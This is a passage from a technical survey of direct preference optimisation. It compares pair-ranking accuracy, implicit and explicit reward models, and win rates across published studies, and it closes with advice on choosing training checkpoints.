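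Scores depend far more on the dataset than on the model. On a synthetic set of model-written answers, most of the models score 75% to 80% summed and above 90% per token. GPT-2 gets 23.9% on SHP's test split but 35.2% on its training split. GPT-2 is older than the dataset and can't have learned from either split, so the two must contain different kinds of pairs.

UltraFeedback needs separate treatment because it has four answers to each prompt, rated by GPT-4. Chen and colleagues counted a model as correct only if it put all four in the right order. The models managed this 1% to 4% of the time. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so random guessing would succeed about 4% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two answers.

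The summed scores fall below chance because summing penalizes length and the chosen response is usually the longer one. If length alone decided the order, every model's summed accuracy would equal the share of pairs in which the chosen response is shorter. The SHP scores, nearly constant at 23% to 24%, look much like this. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the penalty and lifts the AlpacaFarm scores from about 40% to just over 50%. But it doesn't reveal much ability to rank the responses, since most per-token scores are close to chance and those on SHP stay below it.

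### The gap between actual and ideal accuracy

A low score could still be the best the training objective allows. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied their formula for the ideal policy to AlpacaFarm, which has four votes per pair. They didn't know the value of $\beta$ for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the median result.

| Model | Summed: actual | Summed: ideal | Per token: actual | Per token: ideal |
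|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |

Chen and colleagues call the difference the alignment gap. It ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points.

But the summed ideals look too high. A larger $\beta$ ties the ideal policy more closely to the reference model, so the median of the five results should be the one for $\beta = 1$. At that setting, a 3-to-1 vote shifts a pair's margin by only 1.1 nats, and a unanimous vote, which Chen and colleagues treat as odds of about 1,000 to 1, shifts it by 6.9. The reference models start with a little over 40% of pairs in the right order. To reach 99%, nearly all the misordered pairs would have to be within 7 nats of the right order, which is hard to believe because the margins in Yang and colleagues' data had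 a standard deviation of about 47 nats. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a more common choice for DPO, the shifts are ten times larger and a figure near 99% is believable. The gap is probably large at realistic settings, but its exact size is doubtful.

The ideal policy is fitted to AlpacaFarm's own raters, while the released models learned from other data, much of it undocumented. Some of the gap may therefore reflect different training preferences rather than a failure to learn them.

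Ranking accuracy also does not measure the quality of a model's text. Chen and colleagues point out that a developer could maximise it by training a strong classifier on the preference data, and this classifier might write poor text.

### DPO models as reward models

Implicit reward accuracy, which takes the reference model into account, is a fairer test of what DPO has learned, and benchmarks built for explicit reward models can measure it. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such benchmark, RewardBench, which has about 3,000 prompts in four main sections. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response that a person has checked. The rejected response may contain a bug, answer a slightly different question or comply with a dangerous request.

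Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models twice, once using the log-ratio to the reference model and once using the policy's probabilities alone. The table shows half of these models, and its last four columns give the points each model gained or lost in each section without the reference model.

| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
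| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 64.2% | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8% | 62.9% | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0% | 62.5% | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 76.1% | 61.3% | −12.0 | −20.9 | −32.1 | +5.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 75.4% | 64.5% | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3% | 66.8% | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
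| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 70.4% | 62.4% | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 |

All 14 models scored lower overall without the reference, by 11.6 points on average. Safety scores fell the most. A refusal can be improbable and still be far more probable than it was before tuning, and only the ratio reflects that change. Reasoning scores barely moved or went up. Many of the reasoning pairs are programs that differ by a token or two, and a competent model probably assigns the buggy token a low probability with or without a reference.

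The ratio works only with the right reference model. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar but different base model, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. This is a practical problem because some developers, including those of the Qwen chat models, don't say which model they started from. The Qwen results look odd. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scores 53.6% on the easy Chat section with a reference and about 89% without one. A mismatched reference could explain this, but the model scores 90.4% on Reasoning with the same reference, which is evidence against that explanation.

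Tulu-2-DPO-7B appears in both surveys, so its scores can be lined up:

| Test pairs | Score used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat section | Implicit reward | 97.5% |
| RewardBench, four main sections | Implicit reward | 76.1% |
| RewardBench, four main sections | Policy alone | 61.3% |
| Older human preference sets | Implicit reward | 47.7% |
| AlpacaFarm | Policy alone, per token | 53.4% |
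| AlpacaFarm | Policy alone, summed | 42.1% |
| SHP test split | Policy alone, summed | 23.4% |

The weights are the same in every row, so the spread has other sources. Part of it comes from the reference model and part from length, because Lambert and colleagues made RewardBench's chosen responses similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter. The rest comes from how clearly the answers differ. The Chat section mostly compares a strong model's answer with a weak one's, while the older sets record human choices between closer answers. People disagree about those choices so often that accuracy on some of the older sets peaks at 60% to 70%.

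On those older sets, the leading explicit reward models score 70% to 75%, while the DPO models mostly score near 50%. The explicit models also lead the overall ranking, where the best one scores 89.0% and the best DPO model scores 77.4%. But the models on a public leaderboard differ in size, base model and training data, so we can't infer from the ranking which kind of scorer learns more from the same comparisons.

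### Two benchmarks that disagree

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a harder benchmark in which one model, usually GPT-4o, wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so a scorer can't succeed by recognising the stronger author. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A scorer therefore has to prefer a short correct answer to a long, well-formatted wrong one.

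They then compared DPO models with classifiers (explicit reward models) from a single family, Tulu 2.5. For each of four preference datasets, they compared one DPO model and one classifier trained on that data.

| Training data | DPO without reference | Classifier | DPO with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 54.4% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 53.6% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
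| Nectar | 44.6% | 54.1% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 57.5% |

DPO wins all four comparisons by 2 to 5 points when scored with the reference model, and loses all four without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO models have promise as reward models, but a reader who saw only the scores without the reference model would conclude the opposite about the same trained networks.

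A newer benchmark suggests the opposite. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a scorer can adapt to what a particular user wants. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 questions, in styles ranging from terse and legalistic to chatty. Models then wrote a prompt to suit each answer, such as a request for a definition to use in court documents. Each answer counts as correct only for the prompt written to suit it.

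Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, scored against its proper reference model, picked the right answer in 55.4% of pairs. An explicit reward model on the same backbone reached 62.7%, and the two best explicit models of similar size reached 68.0% and 70.0%. The DPO model did only about five points better than a scorer that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four answers the same way. Such a scorer would get exactly 50%, because every pair of answers appears once with each answer as the winner.

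Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice and checked whether the ranking of the four answers stayed the same. The ranking held 56% and 59% of the time for the two DPO models they tested, and 58% for the most accurate explicit model. Stability is weak evidence of quality here, since the scorer that ignores the prompt would be perfectly stable.

### Training both kinds of scorer on the same pairs

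Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained their own models instead of taking released ones. They started from three instruction-tuned models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. From each they made a DPO model and an explicit reward model on the same preference data, with three random seeds, and repeated this for three datasets. They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five others. Averaging their nine combinations of model and dataset gives:

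| Test pairs | DPO implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as training | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| Other datasets | 63.5% | 66.3% |

Explicit reward models and DPO's implicit reward perform about equally well on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model did better in more than 90% of the experiments. Lin and colleagues report a mean drop in accuracy of 3% for the implicit reward and a maximum drop of 7%. The implicit reward can do worse on unfamiliar data even when it does better on familiar data. After training on Anthropic's data, the DPO version of Gemma-7B beat the explicit model on held-out pairs from that dataset, 75.3% to 71.7%, but lost on the other datasets, 66.3% to 68.3%.

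Moving to a different dataset changes both the prompts and the style of the answers, so Lin and colleagues also varied each separately. In one test, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts came from the training distribution but a different language model had written the answers. The implicit reward did worse both times.

In one exception, a 2-billion-parameter DPO model trained on Chatbot Arena votes beat its explicit counterpart on RewardBench, 60.1% to 56.3%, mainly because of an 11.6-point lead on Reasoning.

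### Why the implicit reward generalises differently

The two scorers can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss, differing only in how they compute the final score. An explicit reward model takes the network's hidden representation of the whole answer (a long list of numbers that largely encodes meaning) and multiplies it by a set of learned weights. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to explain why this small difference matters.

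Razin and colleagues first proved that a DPO model can judge answers perfectly while rarely writing a correct one. This ruled out a popular explanation, that DPO models are held back as judges because they must also write good answers, which is often harder than recognising them. For an implicit reward to score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the total probability of correct answers need grow by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\delta$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a policy that judges perfectly might still write one only once in 45 million.

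Razin and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of valid and invalid routes through a network of points. A valid route visits each point once and returns to the start, which makes it hard to find but easy to check. On new networks, the model's implicit reward scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than an explicit reward model at 98.0%. When the 1-billion-parameter model was asked to write a route itself, it never produced a valid one.

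Their own explanation starts from a single training step. Suppose the step uses a pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, and we want to know how it changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$. To keep the algebra manageable, they assume that the hidden representations $h$ stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is then proportional to

$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \rangle$$

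This is positive when the representation of $\bar y$ aligns better with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. The exact wording matters only through these representations, so a good paraphrase of the chosen response gains too.

The change in the implicit reward is a sum over every pairing of a token in $\bar y$ with a token in the training responses. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ, and it tends to be negative when both tokens would have been natural in the same place. This is because probabilities at each position add up to one, so making one word more likely takes probability from its synonyms.

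An invented example with one-word answers illustrates the effect. The prompt is a question about whether the model agrees with a statement. In the training pair, "Yes" is the preferred answer and "No" is the rejected one. "Certainly" and "Nope" are not in the data. The last column gives the result of the formula from Razin and colleagues, without a positive factor that all four words share.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in implicit reward |
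|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Certainly (unseen) | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| No (rejected) | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| Nope (unseen) | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The step separates "Yes" from "No" as intended. But "Certainly" and "Nope" lose the same amount, so the implicit reward does not rank either above the other. Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token answers and fixed representations, an implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% throughout training, even as it fits the training pairs perfectly. An explicit reward model can rank the unseen pair correctly if its representations place "Certainly" near "Yes".

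Real answers are longer, and real training also changes the representations. Razin and colleagues therefore trained four small models in full on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that express agreement and four rejected ones that express disagreement. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses but kept the meaning, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, much worse than guessing. Training had led the implicit models to rank the reworded disagreements above the reworded agreements nearly every time.

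This test is extreme because it has only eight distinct responses to learn from. A more realistic experiment used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. The explicit reward models usually won on the held-out test set and on versions of it with paraphrased or translated answers. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit rewards did at least as well. The same pattern appeared when Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics instead. The implicit rewards did worse than the explicit ones on differently worded mathematics, but at least as well on chat and code.

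### Reconciling the comparisons

These findings conflict less than their headline claims do. The table shows the DPO model's lead over the explicit one, in percentage points, in comparisons that used a known reference model.

| Comparison | Same training data | Test pairs | DPO minus explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Held out from the training dataset | −2.7 to +3.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Other preference datasets | −4.9 to −1.0 |
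| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Chat, safety, mathematics and code | +2.0 to +5.3 |
| Zhou and Li | Not controlled | Same question, different styles | −7.3 |
| Razin and colleagues | Yes | Reworded training responses | About −98 |

How the test data differ from the training data explains much of the pattern. The implicit reward does worst when the test answers express familiar content in new words, and tends to hold up when the subject changes. RM-Bench puts much of its weight on mathematics, code and safety, while at least two of its four training sets consist of ordinary chat, so models trained on those sets face largely a change of subject. The exception that Lin and colleagues found also fits this explanation, because the DPO model's advantage there came mostly from reasoning.

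On familiar data, Lin and colleagues report a tie between DPO and the explicit model, while Razin and colleagues report a deficit for DPO, but the results are consistent. Razin and colleagues trained their chat models only on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues also found the explicit model ahead on UltraFeedback for two of the three base models, but DPO's wins on the other two datasets evened out the average.

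One disagreement remains. After training on Anthropic's data, the implicit reward led by 2 points on RM-Bench, but in the runs by Lin and colleagues it trailed by about 7 on RewardBench, including on Reasoning. The base models, sizes and training settings all differed. RM-Bench also compared only one released model of each kind per dataset, so its 2-point gap is weak evidence of a general advantage.

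Using the right reference model is the most important step in scoring a released DPO model. Omitting it lowered scores by about 12 points on RewardBench and reversed every comparison on RM-Bench, a larger effect than the choice between an implicit and an explicit reward usually has. Using the wrong reference model can erase the signal completely.

### What fixed pairs leave out

In all the surveys of released models, other people or other models wrote the answers, so a DPO model can score 76% on RewardBench without generating any text. Such a score may reveal little about how well the model writes. In the route-finding experiment, a model with 99.3% implicit reward accuracy had a success rate of zero at the task itself. That task was chosen to be much harder to perform than to check. Ordinary chat isn't like that, so the abilities to judge and to write answers may be closer there, but accuracy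 on fixed pairs can't show how close.

Lin and colleagues did extend their comparison to written answers. They tuned Gemma-2B with DPO, had it write eight answers to each new prompt, and used a reward to select the best and worst as a preference pair for further tuning. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 13.9% when an explicit reward model selected the pairs and 11.1% when the DPO model's implicit reward did. A difference of a few points in accuracy on unfamiliar pairs can therefore matter when a developer uses the reward to label new data. But both runs began from the same DPO model, which had a win rate of 10.1%. The implicit reward's lower accuracy made it less useful for selecting new training pairs, but didn't show how good the DPO model's own answers were.

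## Training runs that track pair accuracy and win rate together

To find out whether a model that scores well on fixed pairs also writes better answers, researchers have to measure both on the same model. In the most useful experiments, they save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, throughout training and record each checkpoint's accuracy on pairs and the win rate of its answers.

### One run from start to finish

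Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, using three random seeds for each model. For 1,000 of the training pairs, they recorded which ones the reference model ranked correctly and which ones the policy ranked correctly during training.

For Pythia-2.8B, the training loss fell steadily. But when the validation loss (the loss on held-out pairs) reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the model initially ranked wrong. Until then, it had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already right. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was well into overfitting. Unfamiliar data can't explain this result, because the model was trained on these pairs. The result is expected from the loss threshold, since a pair's loss can fall a long way before its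 ranking changes.

They then measured win rates for Pythia-2.8B. At each checkpoint, the model answered 500 prompts, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test pairs was still falling, so the usual sign of overfitting was absent. A developer who waited for the lowest validation loss would have missed the checkpoint with the highest win rate.

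This part of the experiment used one model and one dataset. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so small changes between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. Chen and colleagues measured the model's distance from the reference model by the change in its weights, which is only a rough guide to how much its answers had changed.

In a second experiment, they changed how strongly the reference model counts in the loss:

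$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta + \gamma c)\big)$$

As before, $\delta_\theta$ is the policy's log-probability margin and $c$ is the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, while setting it to 0 removes the reference model, so the loss depends only on the policy's own ranking. The table shows how much weight two pairs would have in the first training step if $\beta$ were 0.1.

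| $\gamma$ | Reference model wrong by 10 nats | Reference model right by 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

A low $\gamma$ therefore concentrates training on the wrongly ranked pairs, while a high $\gamma$ treats them as partly solved. Chen and colleagues trained models with nine values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 2 and compared the best model from each run. When $\gamma$ was 1.25 or higher, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together as $\gamma$ changed. At lower values, which weaken the reference term, models with higher ranking accuracy had lower win rates.

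Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability a model acquires in its initial training. The second experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate the margin's effect, because changing $\gamma$ affects both how far the model moves and which pairs it learns from.

### Win rate against distance from the reference model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in win rate across a much larger set of runs. Rafailov was also first author of the original DPO paper. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three training losses, for a total of 63 combinations.

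The losses differ in what happens once a pair's implicit reward margin reaches 1. DPO keeps pushing the margin up, but more weakly as it grows. SLiC, whose loss is $\max(0, 1-m)$ for a margin $m$, stops pushing. IPO, whose loss in this version is $(m-1)^2$, pushes the margin back down if it exceeds 1.

At each checkpoint, the model summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. The smallest model diverged furthest, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. Win rates fell least with IPO, which showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

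The decline also started early. Most runs with a weak KL constraint reached their best win rate a quarter of the way through the first pass over the training data. With 92,000 pairs in batches of 128, that is about 180 training steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150. Afterwards, the KL divergence kept growing while the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they trained Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's data with DPO and SLiC.

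They fitted the humps with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for RLHF in 2023:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the DPO loss. $R$ was the true reward in the RLHF work, and Rafailov and colleagues replaced it with the win rate. The formula gives zero at zero distance, so $R$ is easiest to read as a gain over the reference model.

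The first term, $\alpha d$, grows in proportion to distance. The second, $\beta d \log d$, eventually grows faster and drags the total down. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^{*}$. Dividing by these values gives

$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^{*})} = u\,(1 - \log u), \qquad u = \frac{d}{d^{*}}$$

So every curve of this kind has the same shape, and fitting sets only its height and the position of its peak. The peak is broad, so a model at half the best KL divergence has 95% of the maximum gain, and one at twice the best KL has 92%. The gain falls to 61% of the maximum at four times the best KL and to zero at about 7.4 times. If the peak were at 10 nats, a model at 74 nats would be no better than the reference model.

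The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. The data are therefore good evidence that win rate is a hump-shaped function of $d$, but much weaker evidence for this particular formula.

There is also no fixed KL divergence at which quality starts to fall. The peak shifted with model size and training loss, and it probably depends on the starting model too. Meng and colleagues found that weakening the constraint improved the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral model they had fine-tuned themselves, even though KL divergence rose. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already extensively tuned, a strong constraint could work better. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference model has little benefit.

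*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) returned to summarisation with a reward model as judge and fitted the same type of curve. The paper's modified DPO reweights the training data and clips the weights. In one test, looser clipping raised both the KL divergence and the win rate, which was highest, at about 92%, where the KL divergence was also highest. Whether a larger KL divergence is harmful therefore depends on where the model is on its own curve.

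### Higher accuracy without better answers

Rafailov and colleagues plotted implicit reward accuracy, which measures accuracy on preference pairs, against win rate and found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO had a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fit the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, there was no visible relationship. Training loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

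They trace this to the preference loss, which does not fix the probabilities of answers outside the pairs, as in the four-answer case above. To observe this, they trained a small network to choose a path through a branching tree with three options at each step. The network learned first from three example paths and then from a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability onto paths outside the preference data. In three more DPO runs, the probabilities were noisy and differed between runs. The experiment is deliberately extreme, since real datasets contain far more than one pair.

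Meng and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they raised accuracy on purpose. Their method, SimPO, sets a target margin $t$ by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. If $m$ is the actual margin, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m - t)$, and a pair's weight in training is $\sigma(t - m)$. A pair with a margin of 1 has a weight of 0.27 when the target is zero and 0.62 when the target is 1.5. A larger target therefore keeps more weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

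As Meng and colleagues raised the target, accuracy on held-out pairs kept increasing, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. With their Mistral-7B base model, the win rate was 16.8% at a target of zero and 21.5% at the setting they chose. Larger targets also spread out the rewards and lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The researchers suggest a trade-off between matching the raters' preferences and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated.

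This result weakens another of their arguments. SimPO had higher accuracy and higher win rates than DPO, and they take the higher accuracy as a sign of why the win rates were higher. But if SimPO's accuracy can rise while its win rate falls, its higher accuracy than DPO is weak evidence about which one writes better.

### Better answers with lower accuracy

The gap can be even wider. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training with the same IPO loss. In offline training, the policy learned from a fixed set of pairs. In online training, it generated two new answers to each prompt, and a preference model chose the better one. The preference model learned from the same fixed pairs, so neither method had extra human judgments.

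Tang and colleagues replaced human raters with a larger preference model, with 11 billion parameters, which both relabelled the original pairs and judged the final answers against those of a fixed baseline. Accuracy and win rate therefore depend on the same preferences. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Rafailov and colleagues, people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the answers, so a low correlation could partly reflect disagreement between the people and GPT-4.

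Win rates rose and then fell for both online and offline training on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena data. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. But the offline policies were better at classifying the fixed pairs. Their implicit reward accuracy rose from chance to between 60% and 70%, while that of the online policies stayed slightly below 50%.

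Tang and colleagues attribute the negative relationship between accuracy and win rate across all these policies to the training method, which affects both measures, rather than to accuracy doing harm. Offline training directly optimizes the classification of a fixed set of pairs, so it produces high accuracy. In online training the pairs keep changing, because the policy starts writing different answers as soon as it gets slightly better at separating the current ones. Among the offline checkpoints alone, they found little correlation between accuracy and win rate.

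Tang and colleagues also tested whether the policies could rank pairs of their own answers, since the online policies might have learned to judge only those. None of the policies did significantly better than chance. A theoretically optimal policy would, so all of them were probably far from optimal, including the ones that wrote well.

Better answers to learn from did not alone account for the advantage of online training. Tang and colleagues trained offline on a shuffled copy of everything an online run had produced, which helped little except on the Chatbot Arena data. Training on pairs written entirely by the final online policy also improved only slightly on the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the model it started from. Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline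 training only slowly.

### Why some studies find a correlation

Chen and colleagues report a strong correlation between pair accuracy and win rate early in training, while Rafailov and colleagues report almost none.

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, while Rafailov and colleagues measured implicit reward accuracy. These two measures often disagree. When Meng and colleagues examined a DPO model on its training data, the policy's per-token ranking was wrong for almost half of the pairs that its implicit reward ranked correctly.

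The two studies also compared different sets of models. Chen and colleagues followed checkpoints through one run. Many quantities change together as training progresses, so two measures that both rise early will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Rafailov and colleagues pooled models from runs with different settings, so their sample included models from both sides of the hump.

Pooling alone could produce their result. Take five invented checkpoints from a run in which accuracy rises steadily:

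| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 50% |
| 2 | 54% | 56% |
| 3 | 56% | 60% |
| 4 | 58% | 56% |
| 5 | 60% | 50% |

The correlation between pair accuracy and win rate is +0.99 over the first three checkpoints, −0.99 over the last three, and exactly zero over all five. The two metrics can therefore be strongly correlated early in a run and uncorrelated over the whole run.

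The other experiments help to separate these explanations:

| Experiment | Accuracy measured | What varied | Relation to win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first | Ranking, summed | Checkpoints in one run | Together, then opposite |
| Chen and colleagues, second | Ranking, summed | Weight of the reference term | Together only when the weight is high |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Implicit reward | $\beta$ and training stage, at each model size | Almost none |
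| Tang and colleagues, offline | Implicit reward | Checkpoints in one run | Little |
| Meng and colleagues | Ranking, per token | Target margin | Together, then opposite |

Tang and colleagues followed a single run and found little correlation between pair accuracy and win rate, while Meng and colleagues saw the two rise together and then diverge across separate runs. Following a single run is therefore neither enough to produce a correlation nor necessary to see that pattern. The choice of accuracy metric could still matter, since all three experiments with a clear pattern used some form of ranking accuracy and both without one used implicit reward accuracy. But all five results can be explained without assuming that it does. As training pushes harder on the pairs, accuracy generally rises while the win rate rises and then falls, so the correlation depends on which part of the curve the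 researchers sampled. Computing both accuracies on the same checkpoints would settle whether the choice of metric matters.

Zhang and Ranganath see these mismatches as following from their result that a lower DPO loss needn't mean a higher win rate. That result explains why ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge, but not when in training they will. Their early agreement is an empirical finding, and it limits how far a developer can rely on ranking accuracy during training, which Deng and colleagues proposed for AMaPO. Ranking accuracy may be a reasonable guide while the model is close to the reference model, but it doesn't indicate when the win rate changes direction.

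### Results on newer models

All the experiments that recorded these curves in detail date from 2024, and most of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. In the most thorough recent test, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They then tested how well they could have picked the best combination using validation loss.

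Choosing the combination with the lowest validation loss worked badly. Its average regret was 0.62 on four chat benchmarks with AI judges, on a scale where 0 is the best combination and 1 is the worst. For the smallest model, it selected the worst combination. With 4 billion parameters, the best combination would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst ones left the model worse than it started.

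The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put the combinations in the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| Qwen3 size | Lower validation loss and chat scores | Chat benchmarks with each other | Two AI judges | Scores at 30% of training and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.27 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
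| 8B | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

The loss fails partly because its value depends on $\beta$ as well as on the policy. If a policy has improved a pair's margin by 20 nats, its loss on that pair is 0.60 when $\beta$ is 0.01 and 0.37 when $\beta$ is 0.04, even though it would write the same answers. So Mahadik and colleagues also compared learning rates with $\beta$ held fixed. The correlation between the loss and the average score over all their benchmarks still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size. They used only one training seed per combination of settings, so chance differences between runs may explain some of this variation.

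Developers of AI agents have run into similar problems. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes 16 DPO configurations tested on airline, retail and banking tasks. For choosing which checkpoint to keep, it was more informative to check whether the trained model gave the chosen responses a higher probability than the reference model did than to look at the margin or accuracy. The paper gives only three of the configurations as examples, so it is hard to tell how strong the pattern was. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, validation loss was lowest near step 600, but two of the models did best on agent tasks at step 1,396. For the DPO stage, the developers picked checkpoints by accuracy on a development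 set instead of loss.

The measures sometimes agree. In the two DPO stages described in *Thomson* (2026), accuracy and margin on pairs rose, and the final model also earned higher rewards than the starting one on new prompts, regardless of how many answers the developers sampled. But comparing only the first and last models can't show whether an intermediate checkpoint was better still.

### Choosing a checkpoint

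The evidence is strong enough to rule out the common practices of keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss or the one with the highest pair accuracy. Both tend to favour checkpoints from late in training, but in many of these runs the best answers came from earlier ones. A developer who wants good answers should save several checkpoints within the first epoch, including some from its first quarter, and compare answers sampled from each.

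Comparing checkpoints by win rate requires enough prompts. If the two sets of results are independent, the difference between two win rates near 50% has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points with 256 prompts and about 1.6 points with 2,048, the number Tang and colleagues used. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint usually reduces this error. Part of the top checkpoint's lead will still be due to luck, so the developer should measure its win rate again on new prompts before reporting it.

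Sampling and judging take much more compute than calculating a loss, but a developer doesn't have to train and judge every setting at full length. In the Qwen3 experiments, scores after 30% of training predicted much of the final order, though less reliably for the largest model. At 4 billion parameters, choosing by those early scores found the best combination of settings, while copying the best settings from the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the worst. Mahadik and colleagues recommend using short runs to narrow the choice and then comparing the remaining settings on several chat benchmarks. This may not work for the smallest model, because the two judges ranked its settings in nearly unrelated orders.

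Accuracy and loss are still useful for spotting a run that has gone wrong. If implicit reward accuracy on the training pairs stays at 50% during offline DPO, the model isn't learning the preferences, and the data or code may be faulty. The same accuracy wouldn't be a sign of trouble in online training, where Tang and colleagues' best policies scored slightly below 50%.

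## Training runs checked for broken text and lost skills

Win rates don't show what was wrong with a losing answer. Several experiments from 2026 therefore paired preference measures with more direct tests of whether a tuned model still writes readable text and has kept its earlier skills.

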